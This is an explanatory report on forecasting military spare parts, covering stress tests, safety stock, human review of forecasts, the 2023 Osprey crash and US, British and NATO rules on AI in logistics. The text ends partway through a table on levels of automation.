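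Experts need information as much as models do. In 2003, the Army's item managers knew their parts well, but many of their forecasts failed because nobody had told them how large the operation would be or how long it would last.

### Scenarios, stress tests and safety margins

A planner can calculate separate kits for peace and war, then choose one that works tolerably in both. Suppose the average number of pump failures in 30 days is equally likely to be two or four. A planner who uses the average of three would calculate that six spares give at least a 95% chance of covering every failure. The actual chance is 94%, because six spares are more than enough if the average is two but too few if it is four. The squadron therefore needs seven spares to reach at least 95%.

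In a stress test, the planner multiplies the failure rates by two or four, or assumes no resupply for a fortnight, and looks for the parts that ground the most aircraft. This doesn't require an estimate of how likely a war is. For example, a kit might have room for ten spares, divided between pumps and filters of the same size. Pumps and filters each fail twice a month on average, but at a dusty site the filters fail five times a month.

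| Pumps and filters packed | Chance of covering every failure, normal site | Same chance, dusty site |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 97% | 61% |
| 4 and 6 | 94% | 72% |
| 3 and 7 | 86% | 74% |

Replacing one pump with a filter loses two or three points at a normal site and gains about 12 at a dusty one. Replacing a second loses nearly nine points at the normal site and gains only two at the dusty one. The test clearly supports replacing one pump but not two, even if the estimate of five filter failures is only approximate.

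Simulated wartime records can also help developers find where a model fails. But a model trained on them mainly learns the assumptions behind the simulation. General Randall Reed, head of US Transportation Command, named scarce data and "flawed synthetic data" among the remaining obstacles to using AI in logistics (DefenseScoop's *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries* (2026)).

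Wider safety margins protect against many kinds of error, even when nobody has identified the cause, but they are expensive. Stocking eight spares of every part in the example squadron's kit instead of five would add 300 parts, and the kit might no longer fit on its pallets. A sensible compromise is to widen the margins only for parts that ground aircraft, take a long time to replace and perform badly in the stress tests.

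### False data, missing data and attacks on supply

Reed also warned that adversaries may manipulate algorithms and lead logisticians into "catastrophic decisions based on hallucinated intelligence", but did not describe an actual attack on a parts forecast. In laboratory experiments, researchers have changed a model's predictions by altering a small part of its training data or slightly changing its inputs. To do this to a military supply system, an adversary would also need access to its data, and the false forecast would have to pass the checks that managers make before buying or moving anything.

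Forecasts for parts with few records are probably the most vulnerable to deleted or false records. If a base requests a pump twice a year, deleting one request halves the recorded demand, and nobody looking at the numbers could tell the deletion from a real drop in demand. Deleting one of 1,000 requests would make almost no difference. Services can limit the risk by keeping protected copies of old records, comparing requests with independent records of shipments and repairs, and requiring a person to check any sudden change in a forecast.

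Missing data can do similar damage without any tampering. Suppose five bases each need two pumps a month, and an attack cuts off communications with two of them. If the software treats a missing report as zero demand, its monthly total falls from ten pumps to six, just when the two bases may need more than usual. The software should record "no report" separately from "no request", and planners should keep supplying a silent base at its last known rate or higher.

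An enemy can also attack the supply system directly. *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower* (Scanlon, 2026) reported that in the 2026 war Iran struck radars, satellite communications and important aircraft at US bases in five countries. Such attacks can destroy stock, delay deliveries and create new demand at the same time. These effects depend on what the enemy chooses to hit, so past requests are of little use in predicting them.

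Reed's argument is that a regular, finely tuned supply chain is itself a weakness, because an adversary can study its patterns. Reed wants AI to help randomise routes and push supplies forward before units ask for them. Irregular deliveries would make lead times less predictable, though, so units would need more safety stock. If the lead time varies with a standard deviation of *d* months, the usual formula replaces s × √(L + R) with:

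√(s² × (L + R) + m² × d²)

The earlier pump has an average demand of 0.5 a month, a six-month lead time and monthly reviews. A *d* of three months raises its safety stock only from 2.2 to 2.6 pumps. For a part with an average demand of 50 a month and a monthly standard deviation of ten, the same *d* raises the safety stock from 22 to 128. Unpredictable deliveries therefore matter much more for heavily used items, whose demand is also the easiest to forecast.

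## Do human reviewers catch bad forecasts?

A reviewer can improve a forecast only by using information the model lacks or by spotting a mistake in its inputs. Company planners often make forecasts worse when they change them, mainly by raising them too much or reacting to random variation. Armed forces have published little comparable data, but the official investigation of a 2023 US Air Force crash describes minute by minute how the crew responded to repeated warnings.

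### What a reviewer needs

A planner who knows that a squadron is about to double its flying can improve a forecast based on past demand by raising it. But if the model already uses planned flying hours, raising the forecast would count the increase twice. The planner therefore has to know what went into the forecast.

*Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reviews several studies of what experts contribute to forecasts. In one, only knowledge of the product made forecasts significantly more accurate. In another, experienced warehouse planners did about as well as a statistical method when demand was steady, and better when it was highly variable.

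Reviewers also need time and authority. A planner with 30 seconds for each forecast can't phone the squadron to ask about its plans, and a mechanic who doubts a warning needs permission to leave the part in place. But authority helps little if reviewers lack information. The Army managers who forecast demand for Iraq in 2003 could set their own figures, but often didn't know how many troops would deploy.

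Feedback on past decisions is especially hard to provide for spare parts. If a planner doubles a forecast of 0.5 pumps a month, it takes about a year and a half of demand data to tell whether the change was right. By then the planner may have moved to another post. The software may also not have saved the data behind the original forecast, a problem the Defense Department's inspector general found in the Army.

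### Changes to company forecasts

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from three manufacturers and a retailer. Software produced each forecast from past sales, and planners could then change it, usually after a meeting with sales, marketing and production staff. The researchers compared the original and final forecasts with actual demand.

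On average, the changes improved accuracy at three of the four companies. Large changes tended to help, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Raising a forecast was much less likely to improve accuracy than lowering one.

An earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), gives more detail. The errors below are average percentage errors, excluding the most extreme cases.

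| Change | Number of changes | Error before | Error after | Changes in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 4,013 | 29% | 40% | 34% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 3,392 | 47% | 27% | 28% |
| Retailer, upward | 3,049 | 32% | 65% | 51% |
| Retailer, downward | 2,409 | 41% | 29% | 21% |

Raising a forecast can make it less accurate even when demand exceeds the original forecast. Suppose the software forecasts 100 units, a planner raises this to 160, and demand is 120. The error doubles from 20 to 40. If the planner had made half the change, to 130, the error would have fallen to 10.

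Percentage error exaggerates the harm from upward changes, because a forecast can be at most 100% too low but any amount too high. The manufacturers' upward changes reduced the median error from 20% to 18%, but the retailer's raised it from 21% to 43%. Half of the retailer's upward changes were also in the wrong direction, however the error is measured.

The size of a change seems to reflect how much the planner knew. When the manufacturers' planners made relatively small upward changes, they chose the right direction 55% of the time, little better than chance, compared with 74% for larger upward changes. Planners probably make bigger changes when they have definite news, such as a large new order, than when they have only a vague feeling.

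These results may not apply to military spares. Fildes and colleagues left out items with forecasts or sales below ten units a period, which would exclude most spare parts. A forecast that is too high may also do less harm where a shortage grounds an aircraft. Even so, a planner who wants more stock should raise the safety stock openly. If the planner adds a margin to the forecast and a stock manager adds another, the service pays for both, though neither of them chose to buy that much stock.

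Later evidence is no more favourable to reviewers. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Reviewers' changes typically improved accuracy and bias for just over half of the items, though results varied between datasets.

Forecasting specialists interviewed for *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024) gave two reasons why changes so often do harm. Managers react to random variation as if it meant something, and corrections take time to show an effect. For example, if pumps take six months to arrive, a planner who orders extra and sees no improvement after three months may order even more.

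### Overrides of automated orders

Supermarket managers can often change the orders that software proposes, much as military supply staff can. In *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues (2010) studied 19,417 item-store combinations across five stores. Managers regularly moved orders from busy days to quieter ones. They improved on the software's orders because they considered two factors that the software left out. When managers keep making the same kind of change, developers can look for the reason and build it into the software.

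Other changes make shortages worse. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* found that after an item ran out, staff tended to order less of it than the software proposed. They probably judged demand by sales, which stop when the shelf is empty. Similarly, if a base needs five pumps but has only two, a supply clerk who sees that it issued two might cut the next order to two, and the base would run short again. A record of unfilled requests would show the true need if units still request parts they know are out of stock.

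*The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) found that managers also changed the timing of orders, putting off some that the software recommended and rushing to place others that it didn't. For a part that takes six months to arrive, putting off an order could do as much harm as ordering too few.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students watched several gauges during a simulated flying task. Some had an automated aid that pointed out important readings. When the aid missed a reading, the students using it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid gave advice that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

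People can also trust a machine too little, especially after seeing it make a mistake. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) called this algorithm aversion. Participants who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to bet on it than those who hadn't, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. *Forecasting* (2020), a large review, notes that rare but memorable errors can cause an unjustified loss of trust. These experiments did not use military personnel, and trained planners or mechanics may behave differently.

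People in the same organisation can trust software too little in some cases and too much in others. A planner may remember a forecast that left three aircraft grounded and override the software for that part for years, while accepting thousands of other forecasts unread. A mechanic may dismiss warnings after several false ones, yet still assume that a part without a warning is sound.

The study of manufacturers by Fildes and colleagues shows a similar pattern. Planners made many forecasts worse by changing them, but left 30% unchanged. The unchanged forecasts had an average error of about 60%, compared with 38% for repeating the previous month's demand. The unchanged forecasts had the lower median error, so most of them were good, but some very bad ones went uncorrected. The figures don't show whether planners trusted these forecasts or never looked at them.

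Rejecting a model's advice can be justified. The USS Mason's crew ignored prompts, and some of the algorithms behind those prompts were wrong. To tell justified distrust from aversion to algorithms, an evaluator has to check how often the rejected warnings were correct.

### The Osprey crash of November 2023

On 29 November 2023, a US Air Force CV-22B Osprey tiltrotor aircraft had a gearbox failure and crashed into the sea near Yakushima, Japan, killing all eight people on board. The crew had received repeated warnings over the previous 49 minutes. The warnings came from a sensor that detects metal debris, not a machine-learning model, but the crew had to make the same kind of judgement as people who use predictive tools.

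The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* describes a warning system in which magnetic detectors in each gearbox catch metal chips in the oil. When a chip touches a detector, the system passes a current through the chip to burn it off. If this works, the crew sees an advisory in white text, with no sound. If three attempts fail, the crew gets a caution in yellow text, with a tone.

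| Minutes before the crash | Warning | Rule at the time | Crew's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | First and second advisories, 23 seconds apart | No requirement to land | Continued the mission |
| 37 | Third advisory | Land as soon as practical | Continued the mission |
| 32 | Fourth advisory | Same | Continued the mission |
| 22 | Fifth advisory | Same | Continued the mission |
| 19 | Caution: chips would not burn off | Land as soon as possible | Turned towards Yakushima, about 60 miles away |
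| Less than 4 | Detector failure | Same, as the caution was still showing | Waited for another aircraft to take off |

"Land as soon as practical" meant the crew should avoid a long flight, but left the decision to the pilot. At the third advisory, the aircraft was about 10 miles from a suitable airfield, but the pilot continued towards Okinawa, almost 300 nautical miles away over open water. After the caution, the crew did not discuss closer places to land, including a runway about 36 nautical miles away.

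When the detector-failure message appeared, the pilot was relieved, assuming that a faulty detector had caused the earlier warnings. The flight engineer pointed out that the caution was still showing. The pilot acknowledged this, but the crew made a normal approach. A detector failure doesn't show that the earlier warnings were false, and in this case the gearbox was failing.

The crew had other reasons to discount the warnings. Earlier that day the mission computer had restarted three times because of a software fault, setting off several unrelated messages. Only two of the crew said they had seen a chip advisory in flight before. The aircraft was recording vibration in the gearbox, but the crew couldn't see that data until after landing.

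They were also busy. The pilot was commanding all the aircraft in the exercise as well as flying this one, and two crew members were trying to fix an intelligence receiver. The co-pilot hinted at concern several times but never stated it firmly.

The investigation found that the gearbox failure and the pilot's decisions were separate causes, and that poor risk management and teamwork contributed. Its president, Brigadier General Michael Conley, told reporters that the pilots had followed their training in reading the checklists and that nothing suggested they had deliberately broken policy (*Gearbox, Crew Blamed for Deadly Japan Osprey Crash*, 2024). The crew could therefore follow the written procedure and still make a fatal decision.

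The procedure was part of the problem. The Air Current reports that the Osprey programme's safety assessments estimated risk on the assumption that pilots would land promptly after chip alerts, although the rules gave them considerable discretion. In *Osprey Aircraft*, GAO's testimony to Congress, Moldafsky (2026) reports that the programme office had not passed its findings on gearbox risk to the units flying the aircraft.

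A crew can be right that a chip warning is probably harmless and still be wrong to keep flying, because a 10% chance that the gearbox is faulty is reason enough to land. A tool that displays only "chips detected" leaves the crew to estimate that chance in flight, with no figures on how often such warnings have preceded a failure.

After the crash, the services told Osprey crews to land as soon as practical after the first advisory and as soon as possible after the second, ABC News reported in *Japan Osprey crash caused by cracks in a gear and pilot's decision*. Under the new rule, this crew would have had to look for the nearest safe landing place 23 seconds after the first advisory, when they were near Miyazaki's international airport. The rule will also cause more unnecessary landings, which is reasonable when the alternative is losing an aircraft and everyone on board.

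A stricter rule cannot help when there is no warning. In November 2024, a gear in another Osprey cracked without producing any chips, according to *Impurities in Metal Gear Led to CV-22 Mishap; Crew Actions Mitigated Damage* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. Dougherty and Walsh (2026) told Congress in *V-22 Program Update* that in January 2026 the programme began fielding gearboxes made of purer steel. The Air Current reported in December 2025 that a gearbox vibration-monitoring system was also being installed.

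### Workload and review by exception

Suppose 10 planners have to review forecasts for 20,000 items a month. Each planner has 2,000 items and about 160 working hours, which is 4.8 minutes per item if they do nothing else. If they can spend a quarter of their time on reviews, they have just over a minute per item.

Real workloads can be heavier. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* describes a retailer whose four forecasters had more than 26,000 forecasts to make each week. In a 40-hour week, they had about 22 seconds for each one, and they changed only about 8% of the forecasts. Forecasters at a food manufacturer changed 91%. A pharmaceutical company spent about 80 person-hours a month on 17 review meetings.

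Under review by exception, software selects the forecasts that most need attention, and planners accept the rest without reading them. If it selects 1,000 of the 20,000 items, the planners in the example can spend 24 minutes on each in the same quarter of their time, which is long enough to check a parts list or ask a unit about its plans.

The benefit of human review depends on how the software chooses which forecasts planners check. Suppose the software selects 1,000 of 20,000 forecasts for review, and those 1,000 include 240 of the 400 that are badly wrong. If planners correct three-quarters of the 240, they fix 180 and leave 220, including 160 that nobody reviewed. Planners can estimate how many errors the software misses by also reviewing a random sample of the unselected forecasts. A sample of 500 would contain about four of the bad ones.

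A rule that selects items whenever recent demand differs from the forecast will mostly pick out random variation. If requests for a part arrive independently and average 0.5 a month, the part will have two or more requests in about 9% of months. Among 20,000 such parts, a rule that flags two or more requests would select about 1,800 every month even if nothing had changed. Requiring three requests cuts this to about 290 but delays detection of real changes.

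Selecting items for review by how much harm a mistake would do and how likely the model is to have missed something is usually better. A pump that grounds aircraft and takes a year to replace deserves review before a cabin light does. So does any part whose planned use has moved outside the range of the training data. Under a comparable rule, a gearbox warning in the Osprey's case would have gone to someone other than a pilot already running an exercise.

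### Displaying uncertainty

If a planner sees only a forecast of 0.5 pumps a month, two requests in a month can look like a mistake. If the forecast also shows that zero to two requests is normal, the planner has less reason to react. Interviewees in *Good intentions, unintended consequences* said managers often don't understand the difference between a single estimate and a range of outcomes, and get confused or angry when a forecast "turns out wrong".

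A forecast range won't stop every needless change to a forecast. Fildes and colleagues cite an experiment by Lim and O'Connor in which people kept changing forecasts even though the screen showed that their changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money. A range based on peacetime records can also mislead. A planner may dismiss the first signs of wartime demand as normal variation, or conclude that the model has failed when only the conditions have changed.

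A failure warning can also show how often similar warnings have been correct. "Eight of the last 58 parts with this warning were damaged" gives a mechanic more information than a red light. It also makes a false alarm less surprising, which may help prevent the loss of trust that follows a visible error.

### Recording reasons

*Forecasting* reports that asking planners to write down why they changed a forecast can discourage needless changes. The review also reports that preventing small changes did not help in an experiment, even though such changes often do harm in practice. Most of this evidence comes from laboratories.

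A useful record of a forecast change includes what the planner knows, where the information came from, how large the effect should be and when it will end. An example is "Squadron schedule adds 250 flying hours in March." A note such as "demand looks low" is too vague because it gives no source, size or end date. The end date lets the software remove the increase in April, so the higher forecast doesn't stay in place for years.

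Planners can also make better estimates by dividing the question into parts, as *Forecasting* notes. The planner can enter the 250 extra hours and let the software apply the failure rate, rather than guess how many more pumps the squadron will need in March. If demand then differs from the forecast, the record will show whether the hours or the failure rate was wrong.

### Scoring changes against the original forecast

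To score a change, the service keeps the untouched forecast and compares both versions with actual demand:

value added = error of the original forecast − error of the changed forecast

If the software forecast 10 pumps, the planner changed this to 14 and units requested 13, the planner reduced the error from three pumps to one, an improvement of two. Averaging the improvement over many changes, separately for each type of situation, shows where reviewers help. A service might find, for example, that its planners improve forecasts before deployments but make them worse the rest of the time.

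By the usual statistical standards, an evaluator needs nearly 200 changes to distinguish a planner who improves 60% of the forecasts they change from one who improves half. Collecting that many from one planner would take more than a year and a half at ten changes a month, so it is more practical to score types of change across all planners.

If forecasts for rarely requested parts were scored by absolute error, a planner could improve the score by cutting every forecast to zero. A service should instead compare the model's original forecasts with the planner's revised ones by replaying past demand through its stocking rules, the same way it would compare two models.

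A good score doesn't prove that the planner's reason was right. If a planner raises a forecast because of dust and demand rises because of a faulty batch, the change will score well even though the explanation was wrong. Comparing the recorded reason with the repair records would reveal the mistake. Luck should even out over hundreds of changes, so Doherty (2024), in an article on the website of the forecasting software company Lokad, goes too far in arguing from this problem that such scores identify only lucky and unlucky changes. The warning is fair for single cases.

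Failure warnings are harder to score, because once mechanics remove a part, nobody can observe whether it would have failed. Unless the service inspects a sample of removed parts, it can check only the warnings that mechanics ignored.

### Correcting the reviewers' changes

Software can use past scores to correct a planner's changes to a forecast. If planners who raise a forecast typically raise it twice as much as they should, the software can halve their upward changes. *A Planner-centric Approach to Judgmental Forecasting* (Van Hove, 2024) describes research by Brau and colleagues in which this kind of correction beat ordinary adjustment in the laboratory and, in most cases, in the field. Planners who learn that the software halves their changes may start doubling them, so the service would need to keep checking the correction.

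Language models can now make some of the changes that planners make to forecasts. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system in which an AI agent revises a statistical forecast, but only through a limited set of actions backed by evidence. An agent could read every squadron's flying schedule each night, which 10 planners with 20,000 items could not. It still couldn't account for a deployment that nobody had entered, and a service would have to score the agent's changes against the original forecast, as it would a planner's.

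## What do military rules require of AI used in logistics?

The main US, British and NATO rules on military AI call for testing, monitoring and human responsibility, and most of them cover logistics as well as weapons. None sets a minimum accuracy for parts forecasts or lists the supply decisions a person must approve, so each service can largely decide how much to check its forecasts.

### The US maintenance policy

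The most directly relevant US rule is the Department of Defense instruction *Condition-Based Maintenance Plus for Materiel Maintenance* (2020), which is still in force. It requires the services to use condition-based maintenance, including predictive maintenance, on existing equipment where this is feasible and cost-effective and improves availability. AI appears only in the glossary, as one example of a maintenance tool alongside sensors and test equipment, so a learned model has to meet the same requirements as a fixed vibration alarm.

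Each service must name a "focal point" for the work, compare results with planned objectives and report them regularly, although GAO found that most still lacked the metrics for this. The instruction's measures include the ratio of scheduled to unscheduled maintenance. This ratio has the same flaw as the Navy's early targets for reactive maintenance, because it improves when false warnings add needless scheduled work, even if equipment breaks down just as often.

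The instruction's closest thing to a wartime requirement is that monitoring equipment on new weapon systems must be able to collect, store and use data locally "when there is low or no connectivity". This would help at an austere site, but a tool that runs offline can meet the requirement even if heat and dust make its forecasts wrong.

The Department of Defense's *DoDM 4151.25* (2024) requires the services to base this work on reliability-centred maintenance. In this method, engineers choose how to maintain a part by considering how its failure would affect safety, operations and cost, so they would treat a gearbox more cautiously than a cabin light. The 2020 instruction has no comparable method for deciding how much to trust a demand forecast.

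### The 2020 ethical principles

In February 2020 the Defense Department formally adopted five principles, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable (Lopez, 2020, *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*). The principles apply to both combat and non-combat uses.

For a forecasting tool, "reliable" means that the department must define the tool's uses and test it for those uses throughout its life. "Traceable" means that staff must be able to examine its methods and data sources. People remain responsible for developing and using the tool. To be "governable", the tool must have "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". A supply office would presumably need a way to turn off a faulty model and return to its previous forecasting method.

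The principles leave it unclear whether filling a kit for war is a different use from filling one for peacetime training. If it is, the model needs a separate test, but a peacetime test might be enough if the department defines the use simply as "forecasting F-16 parts".

The principles' current status is uncertain. The department, also called the Department of War since September 2025, issued a new AI strategy in January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). The strategy does not mention the principles, but it orders the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with its directives.

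Congress had given them some support a month earlier. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act, ordered the department to write an AI assessment framework that includes "compliance with ethical principles". The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) takes this to mean the department's own principles.

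A Senate bill from June 2026, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, would require AI weapons to follow the principles "as in effect on January 1, 2025". It would also require the department to publish any revision to them 30 days before the revision takes effect. These provisions suggest the bill's sponsor thought the principles were still in force but might change. The bill covers only weapons, so it would not protect the principles' use in logistics.

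### The 2026 strategy and presidential memorandum

Under the January strategy, the department must treat moving too slowly as a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment". Officials must remove "blockers" in several areas, including test and evaluation, and a monthly board can waive requirements unless they are set by statute. The maintenance instruction and the ethical principles are department policy, so the board could apparently waive either of them.

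The strategy's passage on "Responsible AI" rejects what it calls ideological tuning and suppliers' limits on lawful military use, and does not mention accuracy or human review. Defense One (2026) went somewhat further than the text in reporting that the strategy treats responsible AI and ethical considerations as blockers. But a programme manager ordered to remove blockers may see a long trial as one.

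The strategy also bases future funding mainly on how much people use an AI system and on its effect on the mission. Usage is a poor measure of a maintenance tool because false alarms also increase it. The strategy also aims to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. This would have little effect on a vibration alarm, but an AI agent that revises forecasts might change models several times a year. A planner needs about a year and a half of requests to tell whether demand for a rarely requested pump has doubled, so a model could be replaced before its forecasts could be checked against new demand. Testing each new model on old records would be much quicker, but the strategy doesn't require it.

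The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which the president issued in June, requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and calls for "rigorous" testing. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". This could cover using a peacetime model in wartime, but the memorandum doesn't specify what level of performance a system must maintain. Controllability means that people can monitor a system and its results and take corrective action.

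The memorandum holds commanders and agency heads accountable, but the obligations listed in that passage concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy. A commander's responsibility for a bad parts forecast would have to come from ordinary military rules. The memorandum also bars suppliers from disabling a system that troops depend on, or materially changing it without government approval. A company that found a fault in its gearbox model would therefore need approval to make a major correction.

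A policy on AI in national security systems was due by 3 September 2026, and standard testing methods were due for White House review by 3 October. The policy may not cover everyday ordering software, because the legal definition of a national security system excludes many routine logistics applications. Such software would probably come under M-25-21, the White House budget office's guidance for other federal AI. Its strictest requirements, including testing and human oversight, apply only to AI that strongly influences decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety.

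### What Congress has ordered

Section 1533 requires the department to complete its assessment framework by June 2027. The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures and time periods for validating models, and the level of assessment depends on the risk of each use. The department must then assess all its "major" AI systems by January 2028. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold point out in *The NDAA* (2026) that Congress set no performance thresholds of its own, leaving the department considerable discretion.

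A major system must have at least 500 users a year, among other conditions. This test suits supply software poorly. In the earlier example, the software that ten planners used to manage forecasts for 20,000 items would fall far below the threshold, even if an error in it could ground aircraft across the service. A widely used tool for looking up part numbers might exceed the threshold. The department could still apply the framework to smaller systems, but the act doesn't clearly require this.

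Two other sections of the act deal directly with logistics. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 347* (2025) required the department to use commercial logistics AI in two exercises during fiscal 2026, which ended in September. The department had to give Congress its metrics by March and report the effect on readiness within 30 days of each exercise. Congress required briefings to its committees but did not require the department to publish the results. An exercise can test communications and planning under pressure, but most parts will rarely fail in a few weeks of flying.

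*FY2026 NDAA, Section 350* set up pilot projects using commercial AI to maintain ground vehicles. The services must assess effectiveness, savings and cybersecurity risks, and send Congress a report by 18 December 2026. The section doesn't require them to compare the results with those of similar vehicles maintained without AI, so the reports may have the same weakness as earlier before-and-after claims.

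According to the Congressional Research Service, the act also requires the department to write a security policy for its AI that covers data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data. The policy would help protect forecasts based on very few records, though it wouldn't help with records that are wrong by accident.

Congress may add more requirements in the act for fiscal 2027. The House Armed Services Committee has proposed trials that would connect near-real-time monitoring of weapon platforms to logistics and maintenance systems. Basumallik and colleagues report that the House and Senate drafts also include provisions on reporting AI incidents. A useful definition of an incident would cover forecasts that leave units short of parts, as well as cyberattacks and software crashes.

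### Why the weapons directive does not apply

The best-known US rule on human control of military AI is Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials normally must approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before use.

The directive does not govern software that orders pumps, even if the ordering is fully automatic, because the software does not select targets or use force. An automatic decision to send missiles to one base instead of another also falls outside the directive, although it could determine which unit is able to fight. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes continuing disagreement about what counts as an autonomous weapon, but an ordering program would fall outside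 any definition based on selecting or engaging targets.

The June memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, but the order concerned autonomy in weapons, not supply. The fiscal 2026 act requires the department to notify Congress within 30 days of waiving the weapons directive. But the January strategy contains no similar requirement for its board's waivers, which could include waivers of maintenance policy.

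### Britain, NATO and the European Union

The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), applies to AI across British defence, including support functions. Each major defence organisation must have a senior officer responsible for AI, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people. The directive implements the ministry's 2022 principles, which require AI systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure" and to have defined means of human control.

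The British principles are more explicit than the American ones about changing conditions. Systems must perform within acceptable limits, and the ministry must review those limits regularly, particularly when it uses a system in a new context. A Royal Air Force team sending a peacetime forecasting model to a desert base would have a clear reason to test it again, but the team and those approving the model would still have to decide how much error was acceptable.

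NATO's principles, adopted in 2021, closely resemble the Pentagon's. They call for clear human responsibility, testing each system in its defined uses throughout its life, and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Members agreed to them as a common standard, but they do not set detailed rules for each country's supply system.

The United States has also promoted a political declaration on military AI that is not legally binding. According to the 315th Airlift Wing, a US Air Force unit, the declaration covers decision-support systems as well as weapons, from the battlefield to finance and payroll. It seems to cover tools that recommend which parts to buy.

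The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". An air force that uses a commercial forecasting tool only for its fighters is therefore exempt. If the manufacturer also sells the tool to airlines, the Act covers the civilian product. The Act would probably add few obligations for that product, because forecasting demand for aircraft parts is not on its list of high-risk uses.

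### What the rules leave open

| Text | Testing | Responsible person | Monitoring | Switching off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US maintenance instruction (2020) | Cost and reliability analysis, with no specific test for AI | Focal point in each service | Availability, reliability and cost | Not mentioned |
| US ethical principles (2020) | Within defined uses, throughout the system's life | People who develop, deploy and use it | Through continued testing | Required |
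| US Section 1533 (2025) | Procedures due by June 2027 | Department to decide | Department to set validation periods | Not mentioned |
| US presidential memorandum (2026) | Required, with standard methods to follow | Commanders and agency heads, for the rights listed | Operation and results | Corrective action "as needed" |
| UK principles and JSP 936 | Throughout the system's life | Senior officer in each major organisation | Regular review, including in new contexts | Defined means of human control |
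| NATO principles (2021) | Within defined uses, throughout the system's life | Clear human responsibility | Through continued testing | Required |

None of these texts sets a minimum precision or detection rate for failure warnings, or a maximum error for demand forecasts. A rarely requested pump is much harder to forecast than a tyre, so a single figure for every part would make little sense, but a rule could require each programme to set its own figure in advance and publish the result. The US maintenance instruction requires objectives for equipment availability and cost, but these can improve or worsen for reasons unrelated to the model.

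None of these rules requires a test at wartime rates of use, with damaged supply lines and missing data. The US definition of robustness and the British rule on new contexts suggest a need for such a test but do not describe one.

Human approval is the least developed requirement. The AI rules make people responsible for AI in general terms, but don't distinguish minor decisions, such as reordering cabin lights, from major ones, such as cancelling a year's supply of gearboxes. Other rules fill part of this gap. The Air Force's materiel managers are responsible for its demand forecasts. Under US purchasing rules, only a contracting officer can commit the government to a contract, but that officer checks the purchase and may never see the forecast behind it. Airworthiness authorities decide whether monitoring can replace an inspection.

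### Should logistics have lighter rules?

Supporters of lighter rules can point out that a bad parts forecast doesn't fire a weapon, and that staff can often correct it by cancelling an order or moving stock. If the tool works, delay also postpones its benefits. The America First Policy Institute, in *AFPI Priorities in the FY26 NDAA*, lists the logistics exercises among measures for efficiency and readiness. Faster adoption doesn't have to mean less oversight. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, welcomes both the exercises and the new assessment framework.

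The opposing argument is that logistics errors can do serious harm indirectly. A missed gearbox fault can kill a crew, and a bad forecast can ground aircraft when a commander needs them. In the earlier example of a squadron with 20 aircraft, packing four spares of each part instead of five left about four more aircraft missing a part. If several squadrons use the same model, they may all make this mistake at once and have no spares to lend each other.

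Whether to skip a trial depends on how likely the tool is to work and how quickly staff would notice if it didn't. Suppose a six-month trial would reveal whether a tool is good or bad. A good tool keeps one more aircraft flying in each squadron, while a bad one grounds four. Skipping the trial gains six aircraft-months per squadron if the tool is good and loses 24 if it is bad and nobody notices, so it is worthwhile only if the tool has more than an 80% chance of being good. If staff would notice and fix the problem within a month, the loss falls to four aircraft-months and the threshold falls to 40%.

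Lighter rules are reasonable for tyres and filters, which units request often and can replace quickly. They are much harder to justify for a part that fails twice a year and takes a year to arrive, because the service may not discover a forecasting mistake until aircraft are grounded.

Public debate has mostly been about other risks. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the June memorandum as putting fast adoption ahead of cautious governance. The privacy group EPIC criticised it in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), largely over civil liberties and privacy. Rules written to settle that dispute might not prevent a squadron from running out of pumps, even if they protected people's rights.

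## What should be shown before a logistics decision is automated?

The services can automate supply decisions without waiting for new rules, and they have already automated many. According to the *DLA Fiscal 2025 Annual Report*, software placed 94% of the Defense Logistics Agency's 3.9 million orders that year. Automation may be sensible for ordering a box of filters, but letting software postpone a gearbox inspection requires much stronger evidence, because a mistake could kill a crew before anyone notices it.

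### Four levels of automation

Software can take part in a decision at four levels.

| Level | Example | Result if nobody looks |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Software suggests ordering four pumps, and a planner writes the order | No order |
| Action after approval | Software prepares the order, and a planner approves it | No order |
| Action unless vetoed | Software sends the order after 24 hours unless a planner stops it | Four pumps ordered |
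| Action without review | Software sends the order at once | Four pumps ordered |

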